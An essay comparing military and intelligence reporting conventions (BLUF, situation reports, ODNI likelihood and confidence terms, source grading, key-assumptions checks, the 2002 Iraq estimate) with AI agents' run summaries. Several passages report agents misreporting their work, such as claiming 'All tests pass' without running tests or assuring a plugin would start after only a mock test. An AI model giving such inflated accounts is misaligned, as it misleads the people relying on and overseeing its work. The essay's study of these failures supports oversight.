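# Military and intelligence briefing conventions as models for AI agent run summaries

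## Why an agent's run summary resembles a briefing

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking many actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web. A person assigns the agent some work and later receives a summary of a few paragraphs. The person uses this summary to decide whether to accept the work, check it or send it back, usually without having watched any of it. Commanders and ministers also act on short accounts of things they did not see, and military staffs and intelligence agencies have long had rules for writing such accounts.

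Four of those conventions might carry over to agents. Bottom line up front (BLUF) puts the main conclusion or request first and the support after it. A situation report (sitrep) gives status in fixed fields, as of a stated time. Statements of likelihood and confidence separate how probable the writer thinks an event or claim is from how well supported the writer thinks that judgment is, with confidence rated high, moderate or low. A key-assumptions check lists what a judgment takes for granted and tests each item.

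An agent's run is one complete execution of a delegated task, from the request to the final message. Its trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and their results. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, also calls this record a transcript or trajectory. The run summary is the agent's account of the run to the person who delegated the task. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) stress in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that the software around the model logs each action as it happens, whereas the agent composes the summary.

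Runs vary greatly in size. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions of developers working with coding agents. These sessions contain more than 229,000 requests and 2 million agent actions, or about nine actions per request. But at the 99.9th percentile, an agent works for almost an hour before it returns to the user. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, one of the longest sessions took the agent over 1,000 steps.

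### Observed, inferred, assumed

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to repair a payment page. The agent changes some code and runs the tests, and the test command returns 0, which signals that it ended without an error. "The test command returned 0" is observed, because a record in the trace shows it directly. "The fix works" is inferred, because the agent reasons to it from observed records and that reasoning could be wrong. For example, the tests may never run the faulty code. "The live system is configured like the test machine" is assumed if the agent takes it as true without a record that shows it or an argument from such records.

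The weak link is the least supported premise that a reported conclusion requires. Here, it is the premise about production. If that premise is false, customers may still be unable to pay, regardless of the test results.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. An agent rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, a coding tool, and tested whether it would start. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, but it ran against a mock client, a stand-in for OpenCode's actual services. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. The user tried it at once and it hung. The agent had observed the test result but inferred the assurance from it, with no recorded evidence that the real services would behave like the mock client.

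Intelligence analysts already use nearly the same division. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) directive that governs written analysis across the US intelligence agencies, separates underlying information from assumptions and judgments. It also requires analysts to state any assumption that serves as the linchpin of an argument. A linchpin is anything the argument depends on, however sound, and the weak link is the least sound of the linchpins.

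### Completeness against reviewability

A trace is the complete account of an agent's run, and it is hard to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve employees of a large technology firm a web-browsing agent, with a display of its plan, its individual actions and summaries of groups of actions. Nine complained that this material was wordy, repetitive or hard to understand.

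Participants also missed problems in the agent's work. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets, over four visits in a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

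Shortening the account also creates a problem that Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call compression. The user receives a concise result but may no longer see the point at which the decisive action occurred. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich provide a partial measure of how much disappears. Across thousands of real coding sessions, they counted a median of 59 actions per session and a median of four claims in the agent's closing report. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions.

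That percentage is less damning than it looks, because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. Four claims could therefore cover no more than about 7% of 59 actions, however candid the agent was. The researchers also had a language model list the kinds of action that each report implied, then compared the list with the log. The average score was 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect reconstruction, and brevity lowers that score too. We can tell from these two numbers that the reader receives a small sample of the run, but not whether it is a good sample. Readers don't need to hear about every file the agent opened, and a summary that omits 55 actions may be excellent if the four it keeps include the run's weak point.

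Better displays of the trace ease the problem somewhat. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared a structured view of ten real traces with OpenCode's native logs, and its results suggest that the structured view helped users understand runs and locate errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' redesign let twelve participants find errors faster, but with no meaningful gain in accuracy. So the wording of the summary matters even when users can easily open the full record.

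### What the two situations share

A run summary, like a briefing, is written for someone who usually did not watch the work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), and found that they rarely watched an agent at work. One said, "The only thing that matters is the end: what did you do?" Afterwards, many skimmed the agent's outputs and change summaries, took its plan as a fair picture of what it had done, and treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, though one developer read and approved every line. These habits may not be general, because 12 of the 17 worked at one company and the group mostly delegated small tasks, which are easier to check at the end.

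The reader's time is also short, and attention may fade while the agent works. Eight of the twelve participants in the browser study wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else and come back to review. In a small formative study, *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and Dizon (2026) observed that software engineers became less engaged as the agent's task progressed. ODNI similarly requires analysts to deliver their work in time for the reader to act on it.

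A developer reads a run summary to decide what to accept and what to investigate, much as a policymaker reads an assessment to choose a course of action. Yang and colleagues point to another reader, the agent that resumes the work in a later session with only the records of earlier runs to go on. If a summary contains a false claim, that agent can base its work on it.

Briefings and run summaries both have several kinds of reader, so any single format is a compromise. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a developer needs the detailed trace, that an auditor needs the permissions and policy versions, and that an outsider whose booking the agent cancelled may need to know only about that action, who was responsible for it and how to get it corrected. They propose separate views of the same record for these readers. A run summary is written first for the person who delegated the task, much as a staff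 writes first for its commander.

### Where the likeness breaks down

An agent reports mostly on its own acts, whereas an analyst reports on the world from material that other people collected. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted 20,641 claims from agents' reports. Of these, 62.7% were claims that the agent had done something, 5.3% were claims that it had not done something, and 32.0% were claims about an outcome, such as a bug being fixed. In this respect a run summary is more like a sitrep, in which a unit may report its own position and losses, than an assessment of a foreign government's plans.

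Reporting on oneself has a drawback, which Shi and DiFranzo call substitution. The same system that acted may also produce the explanation, the validation and the statement of confidence that justify the action. An analyst can doubt a source, but an agent's confidence level for its own work would come from the same model that did the work, unless somebody adds a separate check. This difference is a matter of degree, because agents also report on the world. An agent that looks up aquarium prices relies on other people's web pages, so the quality of its sources matters as much as it does for an analyst.

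The second difference favours the agent's reader. A policymaker can rarely inspect the raw intelligence behind an assessment and has to rely on the analyst's description of it. The person who delegated a run can often open the trace, and a program can search it. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, the agent had reported "All tests pass." The log contained twelve actions, but the only commands among them were text searches over the test files, and none ran a test. A simple program could check the log for a test command, but no comparable check exists for a judgment about a foreign leader's intentions.

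Having a trace doesn't make it easy to check a claim. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER* that a reviewer usually starts from a reported claim and asks what supports it, whereas a trace lists events in order and leaves the reviewer to work out which of them matter. Longer sessions make this more work. Their tool links claims to records automatically, but it keeps the links separate from the captured records because an AI model infers the links and may get them wrong. Whatever tool the reviewer uses, the trace contains only what the agent did and what came back, so it can show that the agent never looked at the production settings but not what those settings were.

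Analysts and agents also differ in what keeps their reporting honest. An analyst has a career and a reputation to lose, and works in an institution that checks for bad reporting. ODNI requires annual training in the standards and regular reviews of finished products against them, and it maintains an independent ombuds who hears analysts' complaints of bias or political pressure. An agent's reporting habits come from training. Yang and colleagues argue that training may work against faithful reporting, which is hard to measure, because rewards can favour correct code and answers that sound complete. They add that AI models used as judges can give credit for confident closing language. This explanation is plausible rather than demonstrated, although they did find false or unsupported claims in more than a third of the reports they sampled.

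Rules are in one way easier to introduce for an agent than for an analyst, because the same instruction can go into every run and a program can reject a summary that lacks a field. Neither measure ensures that the agent fills in the field truthfully, and the agent may have no equivalent of the analyst's fear of being caught out.

### The evidence that bears on the question

Rule books show what an organisation requires of its writers, but not whether the writers comply or whether readers make better decisions as a result. *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) records that experts at a February 2020 meeting agreed that the concepts underlying ODNI's directive apply in both the public and private sectors. Their agreement is informed opinion that the concepts carry over to other settings, but nobody had tested this on an agent.

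Inquiries into failures explain why some of the rules exist. The US National Intelligence University (NIU) traces the rule on confidence statements to the flawed October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, which used confidence language without explaining it. In NIU's account, the estimate was followed by a 2004 law and then by the directive's first version in 2007. Such histories are detailed and often persuasive about causes. But an inquiry starts from a disaster, so it does not show how often the same fault did no harm, or how often a report with every caveat in place still misled its reader.

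Trials with people can isolate the effect of a format because the experimenter changes only the format. But these trials are small and less realistic. The browser studies above had twelve participants each, and for at least part of the session, all of them reviewed tasks the researchers had chosen.

Studies of agents are the most directly relevant and have by far the largest samples. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 20,574 real sessions. However, three of these studies share a source. SWE-chat supplied 5,785 of those sessions, all 5,851 sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection, and the reports that Yang and colleagues sampled. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker support than agreement among three independent samples would be. Baumann and colleagues also warn that SWE-chat represents early adopters who chose to have their sessions logged in public.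 All three studies concern programming. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for a comparison outside programming, one candidate, a collection of agents operating graphical screens, had kept every tap and coordinate but none of the agents' own words.

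## What the military and intelligence rules require

Each of these conventions targets a particular fault in reports. BLUF, the simplest of them, deals with the buried conclusion.

### Bottom line up front

The rule grew out of a 1980s campaign to improve the US Army's writing. *Effective Writing for Army Leaders* (1986) told officers that too much Army writing was wordy and confusing and hid the main idea. Leaders lost time working out what papers meant, and decisions suffered. The pamphlet's standard for good writing was that a reader could understand it in a single rapid reading. Writers therefore had to put the recommendation, conclusion or reason for writing in the first or second paragraph instead of at the end. They were supposed to start with whatever they would keep if they had to cut everything else.

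Supervisors could enforce this almost mechanically by reading a draft once, highlighting the bottom line and having the writer move it to the beginning if it wasn't already there.

The Army has since withdrawn the pamphlet, but the rule survives in Army Regulation 25-50, *Preparing and Managing Correspondence*, which governs letters and memoranda. Its two essential requirements for Army writing are putting the main point at the beginning and using the active voice. The U.S. Army's *Writing with Clarity*, a lesson for staff officers, stresses that the regulation's standards are "not suggestions".

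The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Writing Course* recommends the newspaper pattern, which puts the most important information first and less important details after it. The course notes that building slowly from background to discussion to conclusion follows the way writers inform themselves. That order feels natural to the writer, but it makes the reader piece together clues, as in a mystery story.

The 1986 pamphlet illustrates the change with two versions of a request for a microcomputer. The poor version starts with how a microcomputer could speed up the office's work, then covers training records and administrative jobs, and states the office's need for one only at the end. The improved version starts with "I request a microcomputer for this office" and then lists three uses for it.

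In a longer and less reassuring example from the pamphlet, the Army's Vice Chief of Staff had asked whether mobilisation exercises for National Guard and Reserve units were feasible. The writer of the original reply states in the third paragraph that an exercise appears feasible within the current year, but in the last paragraph that it appears feasible alongside the next year's annual training, "subject to further analysis". The writer adds that this is an interim reply. The command responsible wanted to examine the results of an earlier exercise before it recommended any objectives.

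In the model rewrite, the question is whether the Army can hold the exercises this year, and the answer is "Yes, we can, but with these constraints." The need to see the earlier results is still there as the first constraint. But "appears feasible" has become "yes", and the opening no longer includes the warning to the general that the answer is interim. The new memo is much easier to act on, but it claims more than the old one. BLUF covers where writers should put a conclusion, but it doesn't keep them from making the conclusion stronger when they move it.

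The pamphlet's measure of quality, a clarity index, could not detect this. The index adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words with three or more syllables, and the target is 30. The rewrite lowered the memo's score from 42 to 23. Cutting a phrase such as "subject to further analysis" usually improves the score because it shortens the sentence.

The U.S. Army's *NCO Primary Leadership Subjects*, a course for sergeants, gives advice that carries a similar risk. It recommends that a writer with no single key idea create one, so that the paper doesn't wander. This is sensible for a memo that lacks a purpose, but in a report on mixed results it encourages the writer to invent a conclusion tidier than the findings. The course gives saved writing and reading time as the style's primary advantage, and accuracy is not among the five advantages it lists.

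ODNI has a more careful version of the rule for intelligence analysts. Their products should also present a clear main message up front, but if a product contains several judgments, the analyst should draw that message from all of them together. On that reading, an analyst with mixed findings should state up front that they are mixed.

### The situation report

BLUF fixes the position of one item, whereas a situation report has a fixed layout throughout. The U.S. Army (2007) issued a manual with formats for more than a hundred kinds of message, from casualty reports to weather forecasts. Each format has numbered lines in a set order. Units had to use these formats for all tactical communications and could modify them only with their commander's authorisation. FM 6-99 has since replaced this manual, so the details below illustrate the method and may not match current practice.

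The formats had to work by voice, because digital equipment might fail or a unit might not have any. An operator fills in the blanks, then usually reads only each line's number and contents over the radio. The receiver knows which type of message is coming and writes each entry beside the same number. If the sender asks for a read-back, the receiver repeats the requested lines, which protects against mishearing. The numbered list also reminds the sender what to cover. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Reconnaissance Reports Guide* similarly justifies standard formats by saying they help reports move between units quickly and accurately.

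The commander's situation report has 21 lines, beginning with those that identify the report. Army Study Guide's *Commander's Situation Report [SITREP]* reproduces the form for soldiers.

| Line | Subject | What the unit enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Date and time | When the message originated |
| 2–5 | Identification | The unit making the report, any earlier report it refers to, the originating unit and the unit it concerns |
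| 6–8 | Place and activity | The unit's home location, present location and current activity |
| 9 | Effectiveness | The commander's evaluation of the unit's ability to fight |
| 10–11 | Own situation | Changes in the position, readiness and deployment of forces, and a grid location |
| 12 | Overview | A brief overall assessment |
| 13 | Operations | Results in the reporting period, plans for the next 24 hours and departures from earlier plans |
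| 14 | Intelligence | The enemy's operations, capabilities and changes in the threat |
| 15–17 | Logistics, communications, personnel | Shortages, outages and casualties, with their effect on the mission |
| 18 | Outside events | Political, military or diplomatic events that could matter |
| 19 | Commander's evaluation | Key points, and matters that need action or a decision from higher authority |
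| 20–21 | Narrative and authentication | Free text for clarification, and a code to show that the message is genuine |

Some of these lines require information that a writer might otherwise leave out. Under operations, the unit has to report where it departed from the plans it announced. Under logistics, it has to report problems that the commander cannot overcome in time with the means available. Because the form has a place for both, the reader learns about them even if the writer does not think they are important.

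The commander's key points and requests for decisions come on line 19 of 21, which is nearly the reverse of BLUF. But the manual's report on the crews available for tanks and helicopters puts the commander's assessment on line 3, with the words "Bottom Line" beside it. A late summary does less harm in a fixed format than in a memo because a reader who knows the form can turn straight to line 19, though someone new to it would have to read through to the end.

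#### The "as of" time

The first line of the report includes a date-time group, which combines the day, hour, minute, time zone, month and year. For example, 3 p.m. local time on 9 September 2006 becomes 091500(L) SEP 06. The manual's spoken version of this example gives the year as "niner-seven", presumably left over from an older text. Making the field compulsory ensures that the report has a date, but somebody still has to update it.

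The time in the first line is when the message originated, and the facts in the message may be older. Other formats in the manual record these times separately. For example, a unit that reports an attack on its computers gives the time of the report, the time it detected the attack and the time the attack ended. The sitrep doesn't have a separate time for each fact, so a supply count from the morning can go out under an afternoon timestamp unless the writer adds the time of the count.

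#### "No change" and "unknown"

Senders fill in only the lines that carry essential information and omit empty ones unless a negative report is necessary. A negative report is an explicit statement that there is nothing to report, such as "no casualties". The line on a unit's own situation covers only changes and facts not previously reported, so a unit that has not moved can omit its location.

The manual's general instructions provide no separate entry for "unknown". A few formats include details to be given only "if known", such as the type of chemical agent in a decontamination request. A sender who doesn't know such a detail can leave the space empty.

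A missing line can therefore mean that nothing happened, that nothing changed since the last report or that nobody knows. Leaving lines out saves time on the radio, but the receiver has to work out which meaning applies or ask. The manual lets senders add information, so they can remove the doubt by writing "no change" or "unknown" in the line, but they aren't required to.

ODNI allows similar brevity in recurring intelligence products such as daily crisis reports. Analysts should note any change in their judgments but needn't confirm the ones that haven't changed. Readers can then take silence to mean that a judgment still stands, provided that they saw the previous edition and the analyst reconsidered the judgment.

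### Nine standards for intelligence analysis

Most of a sitrep concerns things a unit can count or see for itself. Intelligence agencies also have to report conclusions that nobody can yet verify. The rules for those conclusions are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, the ODNI directive on analytic standards.

ODNI's *Objectivity*, an archived web page, dates the standards to 2007 and their revision to January 2015. ODNI has since made two technical amendments. One made the analytic ombuds an independent post, and the other made training in the standards annual. Neither changed the 2015 wording of the standards or how analysts have to write. The amendments do not show whether a later revision is in force in 2026.

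The directive has nine standards of tradecraft, meaning the craft of analysis:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain the uncertainty in major judgments.
3. Distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgments.
4. Analyse alternative explanations and outcomes.
5. Show why the analysis matters to the reader, and what it implies.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
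7. Explain how judgments have changed or stayed the same.
8. Make accurate judgments.
9. Use visual information where it helps.

ODNI's accuracy standard asks analysts to present all the judgments that would be useful to the reader, including difficult ones, even at some risk of error. Otherwise, an analyst could avoid ever being wrong by hedging every statement until it ruled nothing out. Analysts must also be specific about what will happen, when, and how likely it is, so that someone can later check whether they were right.

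The standard on change guards against another evasion, quietly dropping a view the agency used to hold. Analysts should state whether a major judgment matches earlier published analysis, departs from it or covers a topic for the first time. They should explain, without boilerplate, which new information or reasoning led to the judgment. If two agencies disagree significantly, analysts should tell the reader.

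ODNI's reviews cover hundreds of finished products from all the agencies and include interviews with senior readers. These reviews give the standards more force than a style guide has, although a product can satisfy a reviewer and still be wrong.

### Likelihood and confidence

The standard on uncertainty addresses vague words. If an analyst writes that an attack "may" happen, one reader could take that to mean a remote possibility and another an even chance. ODNI defines seven degrees of likelihood by percentage and offers two sets of terms for them.

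| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst who expresses likelihood must use one of these sets. ODNI strongly discourages mixing terms from different sets, because a reader could think "likely" and "probable" mean different degrees of likelihood. A product that mixes them must include a disclaimer that the paired terms indicate the same probability.

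The bands differ in width. "Likely" covers 25 percentage points, while "almost certain" covers only four. Adjacent bands share an endpoint, so a probability of exactly 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". No term stands for 0% or 100%, so an analyst cannot use the scale to call a forecast certain. Experiments have tested whether readers take the words to mean these numbers.

An analyst's confidence in a judgment may depend on the logic behind it, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic.

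Two estimates can have the same likelihood but deserve different levels of confidence. Someone who has examined a fair coin can give heads a roughly even chance with high confidence, and another hundred tosses would hardly change that estimate. An analyst who gives a candidate in an obscure election the same chance, based only on one old opinion poll, should have low confidence, since one good new poll could easily change the estimate.

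ODNI does not let an analyst put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that the minister will probably resign" breaks this rule. A hurried reader could read "high" and "probably" together as near certainty, although "probably" means only a 55% to 80% chance. The analyst should use two sentences instead: "The minister will probably resign. We have high confidence in this judgment because several well-placed sources independently described the plan."

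The second sentence in that example also gives a reason, as ODNI asks. Analysts should name what causes the uncertainty, such as old information or a gap in knowledge, and explain how it affects the analysis. Where appropriate, they should identify indicators that would make them more or less certain. The directive attaches numbers to likelihood words but does not define high, moderate and low confidence. One analyst's "moderate" may be another's "high", so the reader has to rely on the explanation.

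### Information, assumptions and judgments

A statement of confidence covers a judgment as a whole, but the standard on assumptions requires the writer to show what the judgment is based on. ODNI defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments as conclusions based on underlying information, analysis and assumptions. A reader who sees only the judgment therefore can't tell how much of it came from evidence rather than assumptions.

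Suppose satellite images show forty trucks at a depot that had ten a week earlier. The truck count is underlying information. An analyst judges that a certain brigade is preparing to move, on the assumption that the depot serves only that brigade.

Under the directive, analysts should state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills a key gap in the information. This assumption meets both conditions, because the judgment depends on whose trucks they are and the images do not show that.

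The analyst should then explain what would follow if the assumption were wrong. Here, the trucks could belong to another unit, and the images would not be evidence of the brigade's plans. The analyst might also name an indicator that would change the judgment, such as the brigade's own vehicles returning to long-term storage.

The duty to explain what would follow if an assumption is wrong is the most useful part of this standard for a decision-maker. Many reports contain a general warning that they rest on certain assumptions, and readers learn to skip it. It is much harder to skip a specific statement such as "If this depot also serves other units, we have no evidence that the brigade will move", because the reader can see what is at stake and decide whether to check.

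The CIA used the word "linchpin" before the directive did. According to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, policy officials bluntly told Doug MacEachin, the agency's senior manager on arms control, which analysis was useful to them. He later advocated "linchpin analysis", which required analysts to spell out the assumptions behind their argument. He called key variables "drivers" and hypotheses about them "linchpins" because many of his colleagues disliked academic terms.

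Under the directive, analysts *must* use the likelihood terms and *must not* combine them with a confidence level, but they *should* state their linchpin assumptions. The rules on wording may be stricter because wording is easier to check. Anyone can compare a term with a table, but a reviewer has to understand the argument, perhaps better than the analyst did, to see that the analyst has missed a linchpin assumption.

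### Grading the source and the information

An informant's story counts as underlying information under the directive even if he invented it, so the reader also needs to know how far to trust it. Military intelligence staffs in NATO countries show this with a short code, often called the Admiralty code, in which a letter grades the source and a number grades each piece of information.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
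|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's record and on doubts about the source's honesty or competence. The number depends on whether the information makes sense in itself, fits what else the staff knows and has independent confirmation. A letter does not imply the number beside it in the table. A handler might grade a report A5 if a source with an excellent record passes on something that contradicts all the other evidence, or E1 if a habitual liar reports a troop movement that aerial photographs confirm.

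With a single grade, a source's reputation could lead readers to accept a bad report or reject a true one. The two-part code makes the grader consider the source and the content separately.

Unlike the other grades, F and 6 mean "unknown", which the sitrep has no explicit entry for. A source gets an F when the staff has no basis for an opinion, as is usually the case with a new source, so an F is not a lower rating than an E. A reader can therefore distinguish a source that somebody assessed and distrusted from one that nobody could assess.

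The code is quick to write and fits into a radio message, but it omits the reasons for a grade. The reader of a B3 can't tell whether it reflects the source's poor access to the subject, a possible motive to mislead or the age of the information. A grade of 1 depends on the other sources being independent. If two informants heard a rumour from the same colonel, their agreement confirms only that the colonel told it.

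ODNI instead asks analysts to describe their sources in words. The factors it lists include completeness, age, possible deception and technical aspects of how an agency collected the material, as well as a source's access, motivation, bias and expertise. It also strongly encourages analysts to summarize the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together and explain which sources matter most to the key judgments. Readers can then see whether the conclusion rests on the A1 reports or on the single F6, which they could not learn from the grades alone.

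### The key-assumptions check

The standard on assumptions requires analysts to disclose any assumption their argument depends on, but they have to notice it first. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* is a manual of techniques for this kind of problem. It starts from the premise that analysts are limited by the human mind and by incomplete, ambiguous information, often about people who are hiding their intentions.

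*A Tradecraft Primer* lists overconfidence as a common bias, especially in people with considerable expertise. The Defense Intelligence Agency produced a companion volume for its own analysts, also titled *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008).

The key-assumptions check is one of the CIA manual's twelve techniques, and is most useful at the start of a project, before work has accumulated around an untested premise. The manual's example is the Washington sniper of October 2002, who had killed ten people by the time the police made an arrest. A widely held picture of the killer was of a lone white man with military training who drove a white van. The check has four steps, which would apply to that picture as follows:

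1. **Review the current line of analysis.** The team writes down what it now believes, in this case that the sniper is a white man with military training who acts alone and drives a white van.
2. **Articulate all the premises.** That one sentence contains five: the sniper is male, is white, acts alone, has military training and drives a white van. Written as a single description, they look like one finding.
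3. **Challenge each assumption.** The team asks why each premise must be true. Past cases made it a fairly safe bet that the sniper was male, but were a weaker reason to rule out anyone who was not white. The van depended on witnesses, in a region with a great many white vans.
4. **Refine the list.** The team keeps only the assumptions that must be true for its conclusion to hold. Investigators can still use the others as leads, but should not rule out suspects because of them.

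The police arrested John Allen Muhammad and Lee Boyd Malvo, who were both Black and travelling in a blue Chevrolet Caprice. The profile was wrong about race, the number of people and the vehicle. It was right about sex and partly right about military training, since Muhammad had served in the Army. *A Tradecraft Primer* concludes that an explicit check could have prevented investigators from narrowing the profile too early.

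This example relies on hindsight. A check in October 2002 would have cast doubt on both the military training and the van, without showing which doubt was justified. But the investigators only needed to see that the evidence for the van was too weak to justify ignoring other cars.

Challenging the premises shows how well supported each one is, and refining the list shows which ones the conclusion needs. The least supported premise left on the final list is the weak link. The list may be incomplete, however, because people who have worked on a problem together may share an assumption so completely that nobody thinks to write it down. Researchers have run trials to test whether such checks improve analysts' judgments.

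## What inquiries found when reports lost their caveats

Directive 203 is partly a response to one mistaken report. In October 2002, while Congress was debating war with Iraq, the US intelligence agencies issued a classified National Intelligence Estimate, a statement of their joint view. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, investigators found no biological stockpile, no substantial chemical stockpile and no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991.

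Two official inquiries examined what went wrong with prewar intelligence on Iraq. Staff for the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) obtained more than 30,000 pages of documents and interviewed more than 200 people. They tried to ignore postwar discoveries until they had finished analysing the prewar material, which reduces hindsight bias. The Robb-Silberman commission, which reported to the President, published its *Case Study* of Iraq in 2005. It could read the President's daily intelligence briefs on Iraq's weapons, which the White House had withheld from the committee. But it also drew on the committee's report, so the two inquiries are not fully independent.

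### From a tanker truck to 500 tons

The committee found that most of the estimate's major judgments overstated the evidence or had no support in it. Part of the trouble was layering, in which analysts build a judgment on earlier judgments without carrying their uncertainty forward. The committee accepted that analysts often have to reason from one judgment to the next, and objected only to the lost uncertainty. Its example comes from the chemical weapons section:

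1. **The truck.** In 2002, analysts learned of a tanker truck at a small, guarded ammunition store in an Iraqi barracks. They identified it as a decontamination vehicle, which Iraq's chemical weapons programme had used before the 1991 Gulf War.
2. **The movement.** Cargo trucks were coming and going at the same barracks. Because of the tanker, analysts judged that Iraq was possibly moving chemical munitions.
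3. **The production.** If Iraq was moving chemical munitions, they reasoned, it must have made the agents to fill them. In the estimate this became an assessment that Iraq had "begun renewed production" of mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX.
4. **The stockpile.** Earlier assessments had put Iraq's stock at 100 metric tons or less. Analysts now raised the upper limit to 500 tons, "much of it added in the last year".

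The first step was already doubtful. A State Department analyst told the committee that this type of vehicle had several uses, including as a water truck for fire safety, which conventional ammunition also requires. The agencies gave the committee no other prewar report that linked the movements to chemical weapons.

The third step had a separate gap, because even if the trucks carried chemical shells, the shells could have been old. Iraq had never accounted for about 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and UN inspectors had reported in 1998 that the agent in such shells was still usable.

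The four named agents made the judgment look better informed than it was. Analysts took the names from what Iraq had produced in the past and what they thought it could still produce. They had seven reports of renewed production, but considered these less than highly reliable and told the committee that they had not based the judgment on them.

Uncertainty grows quickly when each judgment depends on the one before, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst thought it 70% likely that the trucks were moving chemical munitions, 70% likely that, if so, Iraq had filled them recently, and 70% likely that, if both were true, it had made hundreds of tons. Each step counts as "likely" on ODNI's later scale. The chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, which counts as "unlikely". Iraq might still have had a large stockpile even if one of these judgments was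 wrong, so the probability of a stockpile could be higher than 34%.

The estimate included a box of confidence levels. It listed Iraq's possession of chemical and biological weapons under high confidence and no chemical judgment under moderate or low, so a reader who checked the box for weak points would have been reassured.

### An assumption that nobody tested

Iraq had used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors and, before 1991, hidden a nuclear programme much larger than the agencies had suspected. The Robb-Silberman commission thought analysts could reasonably start from the hypothesis that Iraq still had such weapons. According to the commission's *Case Study*, the failure was that this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption". Analysts came to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding them.

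Most intelligence agencies believed that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the new tubes were also for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, and by that reasoning almost nothing Iraq said or did could have counted against their theory.

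Even some of the estimate's caveats allowed for error in only one direction. The estimate said that the agencies were probably "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because Iraq was so good at deception. This admitted a gap in the evidence, but it suggested that the programmes were larger than the agencies had judged. As the Senate Intelligence Committee observed, the estimate did not explain that the agencies lacked the information to tell hidden programmes from dormant ones. Stating an uncertainty helps readers only if the writer also says how the truth could differ from the judgment.

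The agencies had methods for challenging such a presumption, including "red teams" and devil's advocates, who argue against the prevailing view. The committee found no sign that anyone used them on the basic question of whether Iraq had active weapons programmes. A key-assumptions check depends on someone first thinking that the assumption is worth checking.

### What disappeared as the text got shorter

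The sentence "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" appears in the key judgments, the opening summary and the only part of an estimate that most busy readers see. The chemical part of that claim does not appear in the main text. The official responsible for the chemical section meant the claim to sum up the assessments there. An equivalent sentence two years earlier had begun with "We believe".

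The summary of Iraq's drones also lost a caveat. The key judgments described one drone under development as "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents", but according to the section on biological weapons, analysts had no information linking the current drones to such a use.

Three days after finishing the estimate, the agencies released a public white paper with key judgments adapted from the classified ones. The committee compared the two texts line by line.

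| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological programme | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production", "probably including" the same four |
| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably at least 100 tons and possibly as much as 500 | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
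| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies see "compelling evidence" of uranium enrichment, but the Department of Energy thinks the tubes are probably for something else | Most specialists believe the tubes are for enrichment, but "some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
| Drones | Probably for biological attack, with a footnote in which Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological attack, with no footnote |

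The white paper kept some hedges but dropped some important ones. In the sentence on chemical production, "probably" applies only to the list of agents, and the paper states the production itself as fact.

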